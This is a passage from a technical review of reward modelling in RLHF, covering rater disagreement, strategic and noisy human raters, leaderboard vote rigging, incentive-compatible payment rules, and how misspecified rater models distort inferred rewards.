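Without the cautious rule, DPL did worse than the standard model. The improvement came from penalising answers that people valued very differently, which lowered accuracy by about two points. Penalising these answers makes sense for jailbreaks, where an answer can be very helpful and very harmful. But the same rule would penalise information about the Pell Grant, which some people value much more than others.

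Distributional preference learning (DPL) can't identify the cause of a wide spread in an answer's scores. An answer that splits raters into two groups with firm, opposing views can get the same σ as one that every rater finds confusing. Only repeated judgements from the same raters would tell the two cases apart.

### Why people sensibly disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examines pairs on which human raters disagreed and sorts the reasons into ten categories within four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and rater errors. Only rater errors are the kind of noise that a latent-skill model is supposed to remove.

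The paper also finds that standard reward models don't distinguish unanimous choices from divided ones, and tend to favour one answer heavily in both cases. Bradley–Terry doesn't fully explain this, since under it a 70% majority should produce a reward gap of only 0.85. But when most pairs have a single label, the network must infer from other pairs whether the next rater would have agreed.

### Average, personalise or report the spread

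Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging the rewards of different types of user when one system must serve everyone. Comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant. Changing these constants could change which option is best under a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type", but it doesn't change how a weighted average ranks the options. They consider it natural to weight each person equally.

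That argument deals with the constants but depends on all raters' rewards being in the same units. Noisier raters produce smaller reward gaps, so a careless rater counts for less in the average than a careful one who cares equally about the answer.

Averaging also needs data that most datasets lack. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be approximately corrected if each comparison comes with a second judgement by the same person. To learn the average exactly, their method needs a judgement from every type of user on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

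Suppose one person prefers X by 1 point and another prefers Y by 10. The odds that both choose Y rather than both choosing X are e^10 / e^1 = e^9, so the log-odds among unanimous votes equal Y's total lead, 9 points. The two agree in only 27% of trials, nearly always because the first person chose Y despite preferring X. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact method of this direct kind can learn from the other 73%. Separate reward models for individuals would use the data better, but they take more compute to train and more space to store.

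Separate models also make personalisation possible. In the example with X and Y, the average benefit is 0.7 if everyone gets X, 3.0 if everyone gets Y, and 3.7 if each person gets the answer they prefer. But personalisation requires information about the user, and a student may not want to tell a chatbot their family's income. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

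Reporting the spread avoids both problems by leaving the decision to a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest spreads before deploying a system. This is a practical way to find a neglected group or a badly worded instruction, but a chatbot still has to choose an answer when the developer isn't there.

The reason for a disagreement can help decide between these options. If the task is unclear, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. If people differ about style, personalising has little downside. If they disagree about refusals, the chatbot may need a policy that applies to everyone, whatever the average preference. In the grant example, one sentence about the Pell Grant at the end of an answer might give low-income students most of the benefit and take everyone else a few seconds to read.

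## Strategic raters

A strategic rater chooses an answer for its effect on the result or on their pay, whereas noisy and biased raters report what they perceive, even when they perceive it wrongly. Raters have three main motives for answering strategically.

- **Pay for little effort.** A worker who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns the most per hour by not reading the answers.
- **Influence.** A rater who wants chatbots to be blunter can vote for the blunter answer every time, even when they think the other one is better overall.
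- **A particular winner.** An employee, fan or rival of a company may want its model to rise or fall and not care about the rest of the ranking.

In the latent-skill model, noise depends only on the items and on chance. A strategic vote also depends on how the rater expects the model or the payment rule to treat it, so it is not noise in this sense. The same person can perceive the same two answers in the same way and vote differently because the rule has changed.

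Suppose five raters compare answers X and Y and a filler F that they all rank last. Three of them rank Y first, and the other two rank X first. If raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model orders the answers by their average win rates.

| | X | Y | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| The two X supporters put F above Y | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| The Y supporters also put F above X | 40% | 60% | 50% |

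The X supporters can make X win by lying only about Y and the filler, F, a pair that all five raters actually rank the same way. They would have no reason to lie if they thought Y had no chance of winning. If the Y supporters retaliate, Y wins again, but F finishes ahead of X. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this incentive to the Borda counting that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in reward models, and concludes that collecting preference data is a problem of designing incentives.

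### What a few fixed votes do to the score

Suppose sincere raters choose A over B 60% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41. If one rater in ten always votes for B, A's share of the votes falls to 0.9 × 60% = 54%, and the gap falls to 0.16. If two in ten do so, A's share is 48% and the gap is −0.08, so the model ranks B above A. Collecting more votes from the same pool of raters doesn't correct this error, just as it doesn't correct a shared bias.

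One defence is to fit a separate score gap for each rater and take the median. The next table assumes that every sincere rater has the same 60% tendency and judges 50 comparable pairs, so each rater's estimate has a standard error of about 0.29.

| Raters who always vote for B | Gap from pooled votes | Median of separate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 2 in 10 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
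| 4 in 10 | −0.58 | 0.13 |

A rater who always votes for B gets an extremely negative gap, but the median depends only on which side of it that rater's gap falls. With 500 judgements per rater, the median would still be 0.38 if two in ten raters always voted for B.

This protection depends on sincere raters agreeing with one another apart from noise. If 60% of sincere raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the median and the pooled votes both flip to B when strategic raters who always vote for B make up a sixth of the crowd. The protection also fails if one person can register as many raters.

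The median has drawbacks even when every rater is honest. If the raters' estimates follow a bell curve, the median requires about 57% more raters to be as precise as the average. It also doesn't reflect how much people care, so a majority with a mild preference outweighs a minority with much more to gain.

When raters weigh several qualities, taking the median weight for each one can discard everything they care about. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy, another only about brevity and a third only about warmth. Two of the three weights for each quality are zero, so the median is zero and the reward model gives no weight to any of them. An average would give each quality a third of the weight.

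### A rater who lies about one item

Reliability models can discount a rater who is careless everywhere, as the tests with artificial spammers showed. They do much worse with a rater who is honest on most pairs and lies on a few. Suppose a rater with β = 1 judges 100 pairs, each with items two points apart. If honest on every pair, the rater would pick the better item 88.1% of the time. If the rater instead always votes against a target item that is the better one in five of the pairs, and judges the rest honestly, the overall rate falls only to 83.7%.

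The fitted reliability falls from 1 to about 0.82. With 100 judgements, the standard error is about 0.15, so the lies look like ordinary variation. The model then gives the 95 honest votes slightly too little weight and the five lies almost full weight. If two raters in ten treated A this way in the 60% example, weighting their votes by 0.82 would move the estimated gap only from −0.08 to −0.01, far from the 0.41 that sincere votes would give.

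Looking for raters who are unusually hostile to one item works better but produces false alarms. An honest rater has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of voting against the target five times out of five, so a developer who checks 1,000 raters on 100 items each would still expect two or three such cases by chance. If the target were only a 60% favourite, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the test would be useless. The test also cannot distinguish a liar from someone who sincerely dislikes the item.

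### Training rules that reward honesty

A developer could look for a strategyproof training rule instead of trying to catch liars. Under such a rule, no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining diverse raters aren't strategyproof.

One example has two raters and two features, here called detail and warmth. The first rater values only detail, and the second values only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater votes as if warmth counted against an answer as much as detail counts for it, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and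 the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The paper proves that no rule can fully solve the problem of strategic raters without further assumptions. In the worst case, any strategyproof rule with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which leaves only rules that follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either kind can be terrible for everyone else.

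Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth. Their method has three steps.

1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, keeping every median that the margins of error allow.
3. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

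The median rule is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the fitted rewards can shift the median and let a rater gain slightly by lying. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the bound on that gain is proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover every kind of system that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees require them to cover only the best one.

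The bound on the loss in quality has two terms, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term, but each rater must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. The first term also assumes that the median preference approaches the average one as raters are added. This is reasonable for a symmetric population, but not when a minority cares much more than the majority. The results are theoretical and assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

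Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a more favourable account of ordinary RLHF. They also assume weighted sums of fixed features, and study a system that chooses between two options with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, pooled RLHF benefits each person exactly as much as a lottery that picks a random rater for each question and copies their choice. Nobody can gain from lying in such a lottery if honest raters always vote for the option they prefer.

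Real raters don't always vote for the option they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weak preference for A votes for A perhaps 60% of the time, and could gain influence by voting for A every time. A guarantee against strategic voting that assumes raters always vote for their preferred option therefore doesn't hold at realistic noise levels, where raters can exaggerate how strongly they feel.

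Whether raters benefit from lying also depends on how the developer uses the scores. The X supporters in the earlier example would lose from their lie if the system chose between two random answers, because it would sometimes give them F instead of Y. They benefit when the system always gives the highest-scoring answer, as in best-of-N sampling.

A lottery over raters can cause a large loss when a few people care intensely and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit, but they found only a limited loss on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Some of the 2,387 raters in the chatbot data still ended up worse off under the lottery than if the system had chosen at random, as did some under ordinary RLHF and under the rule that maximised average benefit.

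*The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a different set-up, in which two parties repeatedly curate a model's outputs, and proves that neither can get a better final outcome by lying than by reporting honestly. Another approach charges participants for the effect their reports have on others, following the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes work that applies this rule to combining several reward models, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

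### Paying for effort

The simplest way to give paid raters an incentive is to check some of their work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater who weighs pay against effort and an employer who monitors quality with questions whose answers are known. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a similar model to study two kinds of contract, one that pays a bonus for passing a threshold and one in which pay rises steadily with measured quality.

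Suppose careful work on a batch costs a rater $10 worth of effort. A careful rater correctly answers 90% of the questions whose answers the employer already knows, and a careless one 50%. If the employer hides ten of these known questions in the batch and pays a bonus for at least eight correct answers, the careful rater earns it 93% of the time and the careless one 5%. Careful work is then worthwhile for any bonus above about $11.40. With three known questions that must all be answered correctly, the bonus would need to exceed about $16.60.

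This works only if raters can't recognise the known questions. It also does little about the other two motives, since someone who wants to promote a particular model can answer every known question correctly and lie about the rest.

### Paying for honest opinions

Many judgements about chatbot answers have no known right answer to check against, so peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. Paying for agreement, the obvious rule, can suppress minority views. A rater who finds a serious flaw in an answer may still expect 60% of their peers to approve it, and would then earn more by approving it too.

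Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for pairwise comparisons that doesn't reward a vote merely for being popular. When one rater compares A with B, the rule also uses a third item, C, which a second rater compares with B and a third rater compares with A.

- If the rater picks A, they gain when C beats B and lose when C beats A.
- If the rater picks B, the gains and losses are reversed.

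Someone who perceives A as better than B should expect C to do better against B than against A. Suppose the three items have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order, and each of C's two outcomes adds or subtracts one unit of pay. Honest voting then earns 0.33 units per comparison on average, random clicking earns 0, and reversing every vote loses 0.33.

The proof assumes that raters share the same beliefs about how comparisons work, that the items look alike in advance, that win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and that raters care only about their average pay. Even then, honesty is a rater's best choice only if the others are honest. Raters would earn just as much if they all reversed their votes, so payments, like reliability models, can't determine which end of the scale is better. Real data on sushi and music preferences didn't fully satisfy the assumptions,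 but the rule still gave raters a stronger incentive to be honest than to misreport.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, also pay raters for agreement, but on pairwise orderings instead of approval. Each rater ranks several items and is paid according to how many pairs a random peer orders the same way. If neither item in a pair is favored in advance, even a weak impression that one is better makes it more likely that a peer has the same impression. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 again, an honest rater agrees with an honest peer on 67% of pairs, and a rater who reverses every vote agrees on 33%.

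This rule allows some raters to be noisier than others. The guarantee covers cautious raters as well as those who maximise their average pay, because honest reporting gives at least as good a chance as lying of exceeding any given amount of pay. The conditions hold for Thurstone's model with a suitable prior. However, the rule needs at least two raters to judge each pair, while *Carrot and Stick* can work with one judgement per pair.

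Both rules fail if raters know in advance what their peers will favour. Suppose a rater prefers a short answer but knows that most people vote for longer ones. Under either rule, the rater expects to earn more by voting for the longer answer. The payments therefore reinforce a shared bias and can lead raters with a sincere minority preference to report the majority's view.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants makes it unnecessary. But someone who expects to gain more from changing the ranking than from the payment will still lie.

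### Protecting a rating

Games provide early evidence of strategic behaviour. The TrueSkill service displayed ratings, and Herbrich and colleagues noted that players often saw theirs as a reward or punishment. Some stopped playing to protect their rating. Stopping after a lucky run keeps the rating high, whereas further games would bring it back down. TrueSkill treats the lack of further games as a lack of data, although players may have stopped because of their rating.

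AI developers can exploit luck in much the same way by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4's release. Some of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

In a direct test, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance easily explains the difference. This supports their argument, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from chance. If a developer submitted 27 identical models, the highest score would overstate their quality by about 20 points on average.

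Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Part of a gap like this may reflect a real preference among voters, even if they prefer one version only for its style. That part of the gap persists as new votes arrive, while any advantage from a lucky score fades.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, but elsewhere in the same paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, says the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose assumed width determines the result. The rebuttal's own simulation, with up to 50 identical models, produced an effect about a tenth as large as the one it disputes.

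Arena, which operates the site, replied that all developers may test several versions and that fresh votes quickly remove the selection bias. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. It had also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, added a public log of changes to the ranking method.

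### Coordinated votes

Other studies simulated voters who wanted to promote a particular model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds of coordinated votes could improve a model's rank. All the scores are fitted together, so a vote can affect models that weren't in the comparison. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also found that a low-ranked model could climb many places.

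*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested three tactics on the site's data: insincere votes, strategic choices about which models enter, and strategic choices of prompts. All three changed models' rankings. The dataset was smaller than the full leaderboard, and the main results assumed that voters could tell which model wrote each answer. These simulations don't measure how often people rig real votes. Min and colleagues had warned the operators before publishing.

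Ranks also exaggerate the effect on scores. The 17 points between the two identical models spanned four places, but a 17-point lead means winning only 52.4% of comparisons. A small shift in reward matters more in training when the system always picks the highest-scoring answer, because the shift can change which answer it picks.

### How little is known about paid raters

Hardly any published evidence shows how often paid raters misreport their preferences to influence a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that RLHF methods largely do not address strategic behaviour. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the theory has concentrated on contracted workers. That paper instead studies how to filter and weight judgements from a chatbot's unvetted users.

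Paid raters plausibly have a strong motive to save effort and a weaker one to steer the model. Many won't know how a developer will use their votes, and one person in a large pool has little influence. In the 60% example, one rater in a pool of 1,000 who always votes for B lowers the gap by 0.002. One such rater in a pool of 20 lowers it from 0.41 to 0.28, so a rater who wants to steer the model has much more influence in a small pool of specialists.

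A developer could test for strategic rating by telling a random half of the raters that their votes will shape a chatbot they'll use themselves, and telling the others nothing about the purpose. If the information changed a 60% preference to 50%, about 200 independent judgements in each group would put the difference at two standard errors. A difference would not by itself show strategic rating, because raters who expect to use the chatbot may also read the answers more carefully.

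## How errors in the rater model reach the reward, and how to choose a model

No rater model will include every lapse, bias and motive, so a developer needs to know how wrong the reward can become when the model is slightly wrong. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations (records of what a person did) instead of from choices between two answers. Researchers again usually model the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person is more likely to take actions with higher long-run value.

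### A tiny modelling error that ruins the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove an alarming result and a reassuring one. In both, they measure error in the model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for the same reward, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

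When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, even a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are worth more if the person's reward parameter is near 1, and low numbers are worth more if it is near 0. If the only choice in the data is 1, the model infers a parameter near 1. But the parameter may be near 0 if the person also greatly overvalues a narrow range of numbers up to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the person almost never picks from it, so their overall behaviour stays very close to the model.

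This example is contrived. The person's quirk has to affect exactly the recorded actions, and someone who almost never chooses those actions would almost never have produced those data. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice.

### When the error stays in proportion

The reassuring result is a bound:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

It requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-likelihood must curve downwards by at least c in every direction as the reward parameters change. The log-likelihood then has one peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola.

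With unlimited data, the reason is short. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability that the model gave to what actually happened).

1. At the true reward, the assumed model's log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by exactly the divergence.
2. Fitting moves the reward elsewhere only to reduce that loss, and it can't reduce it by more than the divergence.
3. Under the condition, the loss at a distance d from the fitted reward is at least (c/2)d² above its minimum. So (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence.

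Hong and colleagues assume the condition for both the person and the model, but the argument above requires it only for the assumed model, which a developer can inspect. Their theorem compares two fits to the same data, so its bound excludes ordinary sampling error.

The condition can fail in very simple tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a person stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid. Going up is the best move if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing the person go up supports two separate ranges, so the likelihood has two peaks.

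Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to use. The paper bounds the divergence caused by a person's false beliefs about where their moves lead. In the paper's gridworld, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, the bound is 75,000 times the error in the beliefs.

In experiments, the researchers simulated people who overestimated their control, people who were short-sighted and people who were still learning a lunar-landing game. In each case, the reward error grew smoothly, but less than proportionally, as the simulated people diverged from the assumed model. The researchers also recorded ten real players, trained a model to imitate them, and mixed it with a model that assumed near-perfect play. The reward error shrank as the imitation model's share of the mixture grew.

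That last test is easy, because each step moves the model straight towards the truth and the only number to infer is the position of the landing pad. Developers usually correct one bias at a time. Suppose raters overrate answer B by one point because it is long and underrate it by one point because it is blunt. A model that includes neither bias gets the right score, because the two errors cancel. A model that corrects only for length is more realistic, but its score is one point too low. This is consistent with the theorem, because the divergence measures how well the model predicts behaviour, and the half-corrected model predicts it worse.

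### What carries over to comparisons

For one pair under Bradley–Terry, the curvature of the log-likelihood is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win rate. The curvature is 0.25 for an even pair and falls towards zero as the pair becomes more lopsided. The condition therefore holds for score gaps up to some limit, and a higher limit means a smaller c.

The next table shows the effect of using a model without lapses when raters lapse on 2% of comparisons. Lapses at this rate change each win rate by at most one percentage point.

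| True gap | Fitted gap | Error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

The bound is nearly exact for gaps up to 2. With the same raters and the same model, the error grows about seventyfold between a gap of 1 and a gap of 6, so a rough rater model is good enough for close pairs but dangerous for lopsided ones.

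When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the logistic regression that Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, c also depends on which answers raters compared. If two features always rise and fall together, raising one weight and lowering the other by a matching amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no positive c exists. At a correlation of 0.9 between two standardised features, the lowest curvature is a tenth of what it would be for uncorrelated features, so the bound is ten times as large. At 0.99, the bound is a hundred times as large. The bound doesn't apply to the weights of a neural reward model, because the likelihood isn't concave in them.

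Comparisons allow a more plausible version of the contrived person's error. A single comparison has only two outcomes, so the error can't be confined to a small set of actions, but it can be confined to a small share of the pairs. Suppose raters follow the model except on 1% of pairs, where one answer contains an invented citation and they prefer it by two points instead of rejecting it by two. The average divergence is only 0.015, yet the reward for those answers is wrong by four points, and a search for the highest-scoring answer will find them.

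*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies Bradley–Terry comparisons of behaviour in an environment whose state is partly hidden, so the learner has to estimate it. Errors in those estimates add a term to the reward error, on top of the usual term for having a limited number of comparisons.

### A harsher verdict from a different measure

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the reassuring reading of Hong and colleagues' result. They object that real data rarely single out one reward, that Hong and colleagues left strong log-concavity largely unexamined, and that squared distance is the wrong measure. A reward function with very small values and its negative are close in squared distance, but they rank all possible behaviours in opposite orders.

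If we measure reward error with a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all behaviours the same way, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a small error after even a tiny change in the observed behaviour. A similar problem arises in comparisons when two answers are nearly tied. A reward gap of 0.01 between them gives a win rate of 50.25% and a gap of −0.01 gives 49.75%, so a change of half a percentage point reverses their order. Whether that counts as a large error depends on how the reward is used. Someone choosing between those two answers, for example, loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one.

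Skalse and Abate's result about the discount rate, which sets how much less a delayed reward counts, is more worrying. Suppose entering a room gains 990 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000. At a discount rate of 0.99 per step, the two cancel. At 0.98, each visit is worth 10 points. With larger gains and losses, the same error can change the value of a visit by any amount. Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors in the discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, rule out any useful guarantee. They add that some guarantees might still be possible if such rewards are excluded in advance, provided the true reward isn't among them.

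If the model has the wrong overall noise level for a Boltzmann-rational person, the inferred reward still ranks all behaviours correctly, so this error is harmless by their measure.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that earlier robustness results by the same researchers have similar implications for RLHF. That seems right for raters who watch clips or judge long tasks, but it is less clear for single chatbot answers, where there is no delayed reward to discount and the answer doesn't determine the next user's prompt.

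### When a wrong model is worse than no data

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of a person worsens reward inference. They had to use simulated people, because a real person's true reward isn't available to check the inference against. The simulated people had various irrationalities, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. A learner then inferred the reward using either the correct model of the person or a Boltzmann-rational one.

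Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the data and keep its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. A learner using the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the bigger one.

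The length example from the section on biased raters shows how data can make a model's predictions worse than they were with no data. Before any labels, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being better, and the log loss on the true order is 0.69. After 100 labels from raters who overrate length, the model gives the true order a probability of 0.8%, and the log loss is 4.8.

When the model of the person was correct, irrational people were often more informative than rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, the log loss before any evidence was 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced it only to 1.383, because this driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward. Watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690, because that driver went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. Noise is similarly informative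 in comparisons. A rater without noise always picks the better answer, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, so only noisy choices carry information about the size of the gap.

Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. For example, if raters add one point to the longer answer's score, assuming any bias between zero and two points gives a smaller error than assuming none.

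Some wrong assumptions are also safer than their opposites. The RLHF survey describes work by Milli and Dragan on people who either pursue the task directly or act to teach the learner. Treating a teacher as someone just doing the task always did less harm than the reverse mistake.

For clips of behaviour, a developer must also decide which quantity to assume raters compare. Suppose the agent earns a point in one clip but ends in a dead end, while in another it earns nothing but ends one step from a large prize. A rater who adds up the rewards shown prefers the first clip, but one who thinks ahead prefers the second. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) fits rewards to the same human choices under two models, one based on the rewards within the clip and one based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The paper also tries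 to change how people choose so that their choices fit the model.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu, who ran the study of unnoticed swaps described in the section on inconsistent raters, also tested how wrong labels affect real reward models. He trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels flipped.

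Flipping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers, but accuracy on unaltered test labels barely changed.

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Bradley–Terry predicts both effects, as it did for raters who click at random. If 16.3% of labels flip, a 90% win rate becomes 77% and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.21, but the majority still favours the same answer.

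Gemma's higher tolerance is harder to interpret. With 32.6% of labels flipped at random, a well-calibrated model should keep at most 35% of any gap, but Gemma kept half. It may have been underconfident with the clean labels or overconfident with the corrupted ones.

In practice, flipping labels did change the order. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% flipped, it reversed 20%. Accuracy fell by much less, because many reversals made DeBERTa agree with test labels it had disagreed with.

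Flips on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal nearly vanished and DeBERTa reversed 40% of its preferences. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so if this result holds generally, most of their mistakes are of the more damaging kind.

The result is surprising, though, because a flipped label on an obvious pair should pull the model harder than one on a close pair. Wu says that close pairs supply most of the learning signal, which is true while the labels are correct. In a simple example with a single-feature reward and ten pairs, three pairs differ by 4 units, four by 2 and three by 0.5. Flipping the labels on the three widest pairs reverses the fitted reward, while flipping them on the three closest leaves the order unchanged. A network with thousands of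 features might not behave this way, but someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on its result.

Wu then used the corrupted DeBERTa models for best-of-N sampling. A chatbot generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored the selected answer. With clean labels, selecting from 64 answers raised the clean model's score by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, selection produced essentially no gain in that score, even though the corrupted model's own score for the selected answer kept rising with the number of answers.

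Any scoring rule would show that rise, even one that assigned scores at random, because the highest of 64 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising reward during selection is therefore no evidence that the answers are improving. At a 50% flip rate the labels contain no information, but the scores still weren't random, because their rank correlation with answer length was 0.39.

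These experiments have limits. HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels, so the flips add to existing noise. The clean reward model is an imperfect evaluator, and Wu didn't train a chatbot on the corrupted rewards. The flips are random, so they also don't show the effect of a bias that raters share.

### Why a better fit can't settle the choice

Suppose B, the longer of two answers, wins 62.2% of its comparisons with A. At least four explanations predict exactly that.

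| Lead of B in true score | What the raters do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Follow Bradley–Terry |
| −0.5 | Overrate the longer answer by one point |
| −0.5 | Reverse their judgements (β = −1) |
| 0 | Ignore quality and pick the longer answer 62.2% of the time |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which is the rule, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

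Most of the paper argues that the usual solution, preferring the simplest explanation, fails. If a reward and planner explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and the opposite planner, and that pair is about as simple. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that the person values each action they take for its own sake and is therefore perfectly rational.

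The argument that a sensible explanation is more complicated than these is less rigorous. The paper presents it as a conjecture, based on how much detail a full account of human bias would need. The part about opposites is enough to cause problems, and we have already seen it in the reliability models that fit equally well when the signs of every score and every β are reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

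*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people choose between clips with logistic noise, based on the rewards shown plus the value they expect afterwards. It shows that their reward can then be recovered even if their expectations are false, for instance if they wrongly believe that a robot can't move through walls. This doesn't refute the impossibility result, because the recovery depends on the assumed choice rule. Learning people's biases from data is harder. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Shah and others that tried to do so with demonstrations from similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

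Both rows of the table fit the votes equally well, but a chatbot trained on the first row will write longer answers, and one trained on the second will write shorter ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the impossibility paper, contrasts preferences with physical theories, which it grants are interchangeable when they make identical predictions.

Some of the assumptions a developer needs are more contentious than others. It is safe to treat a preference for the answer on the left of the screen as bias, but treating a preference for longer answers as bias is a judgement about what answers are for, and the developer should state it openly.

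### A procedure for choosing

Fit can still rule out many models, and simulation can show how much the remaining choice matters.

1. Simulate raters with known scores, using the same pairs, the same number of raters and the same number of judgements per rater as the real dataset. Include raters who lapse, raters who differ in reliability and raters who share a bias, and at least one kind that none of the candidate models can represent.
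2. Fit every candidate model to every simulated dataset. Record the errors in the gaps, in the order and in the choice of the best answer.
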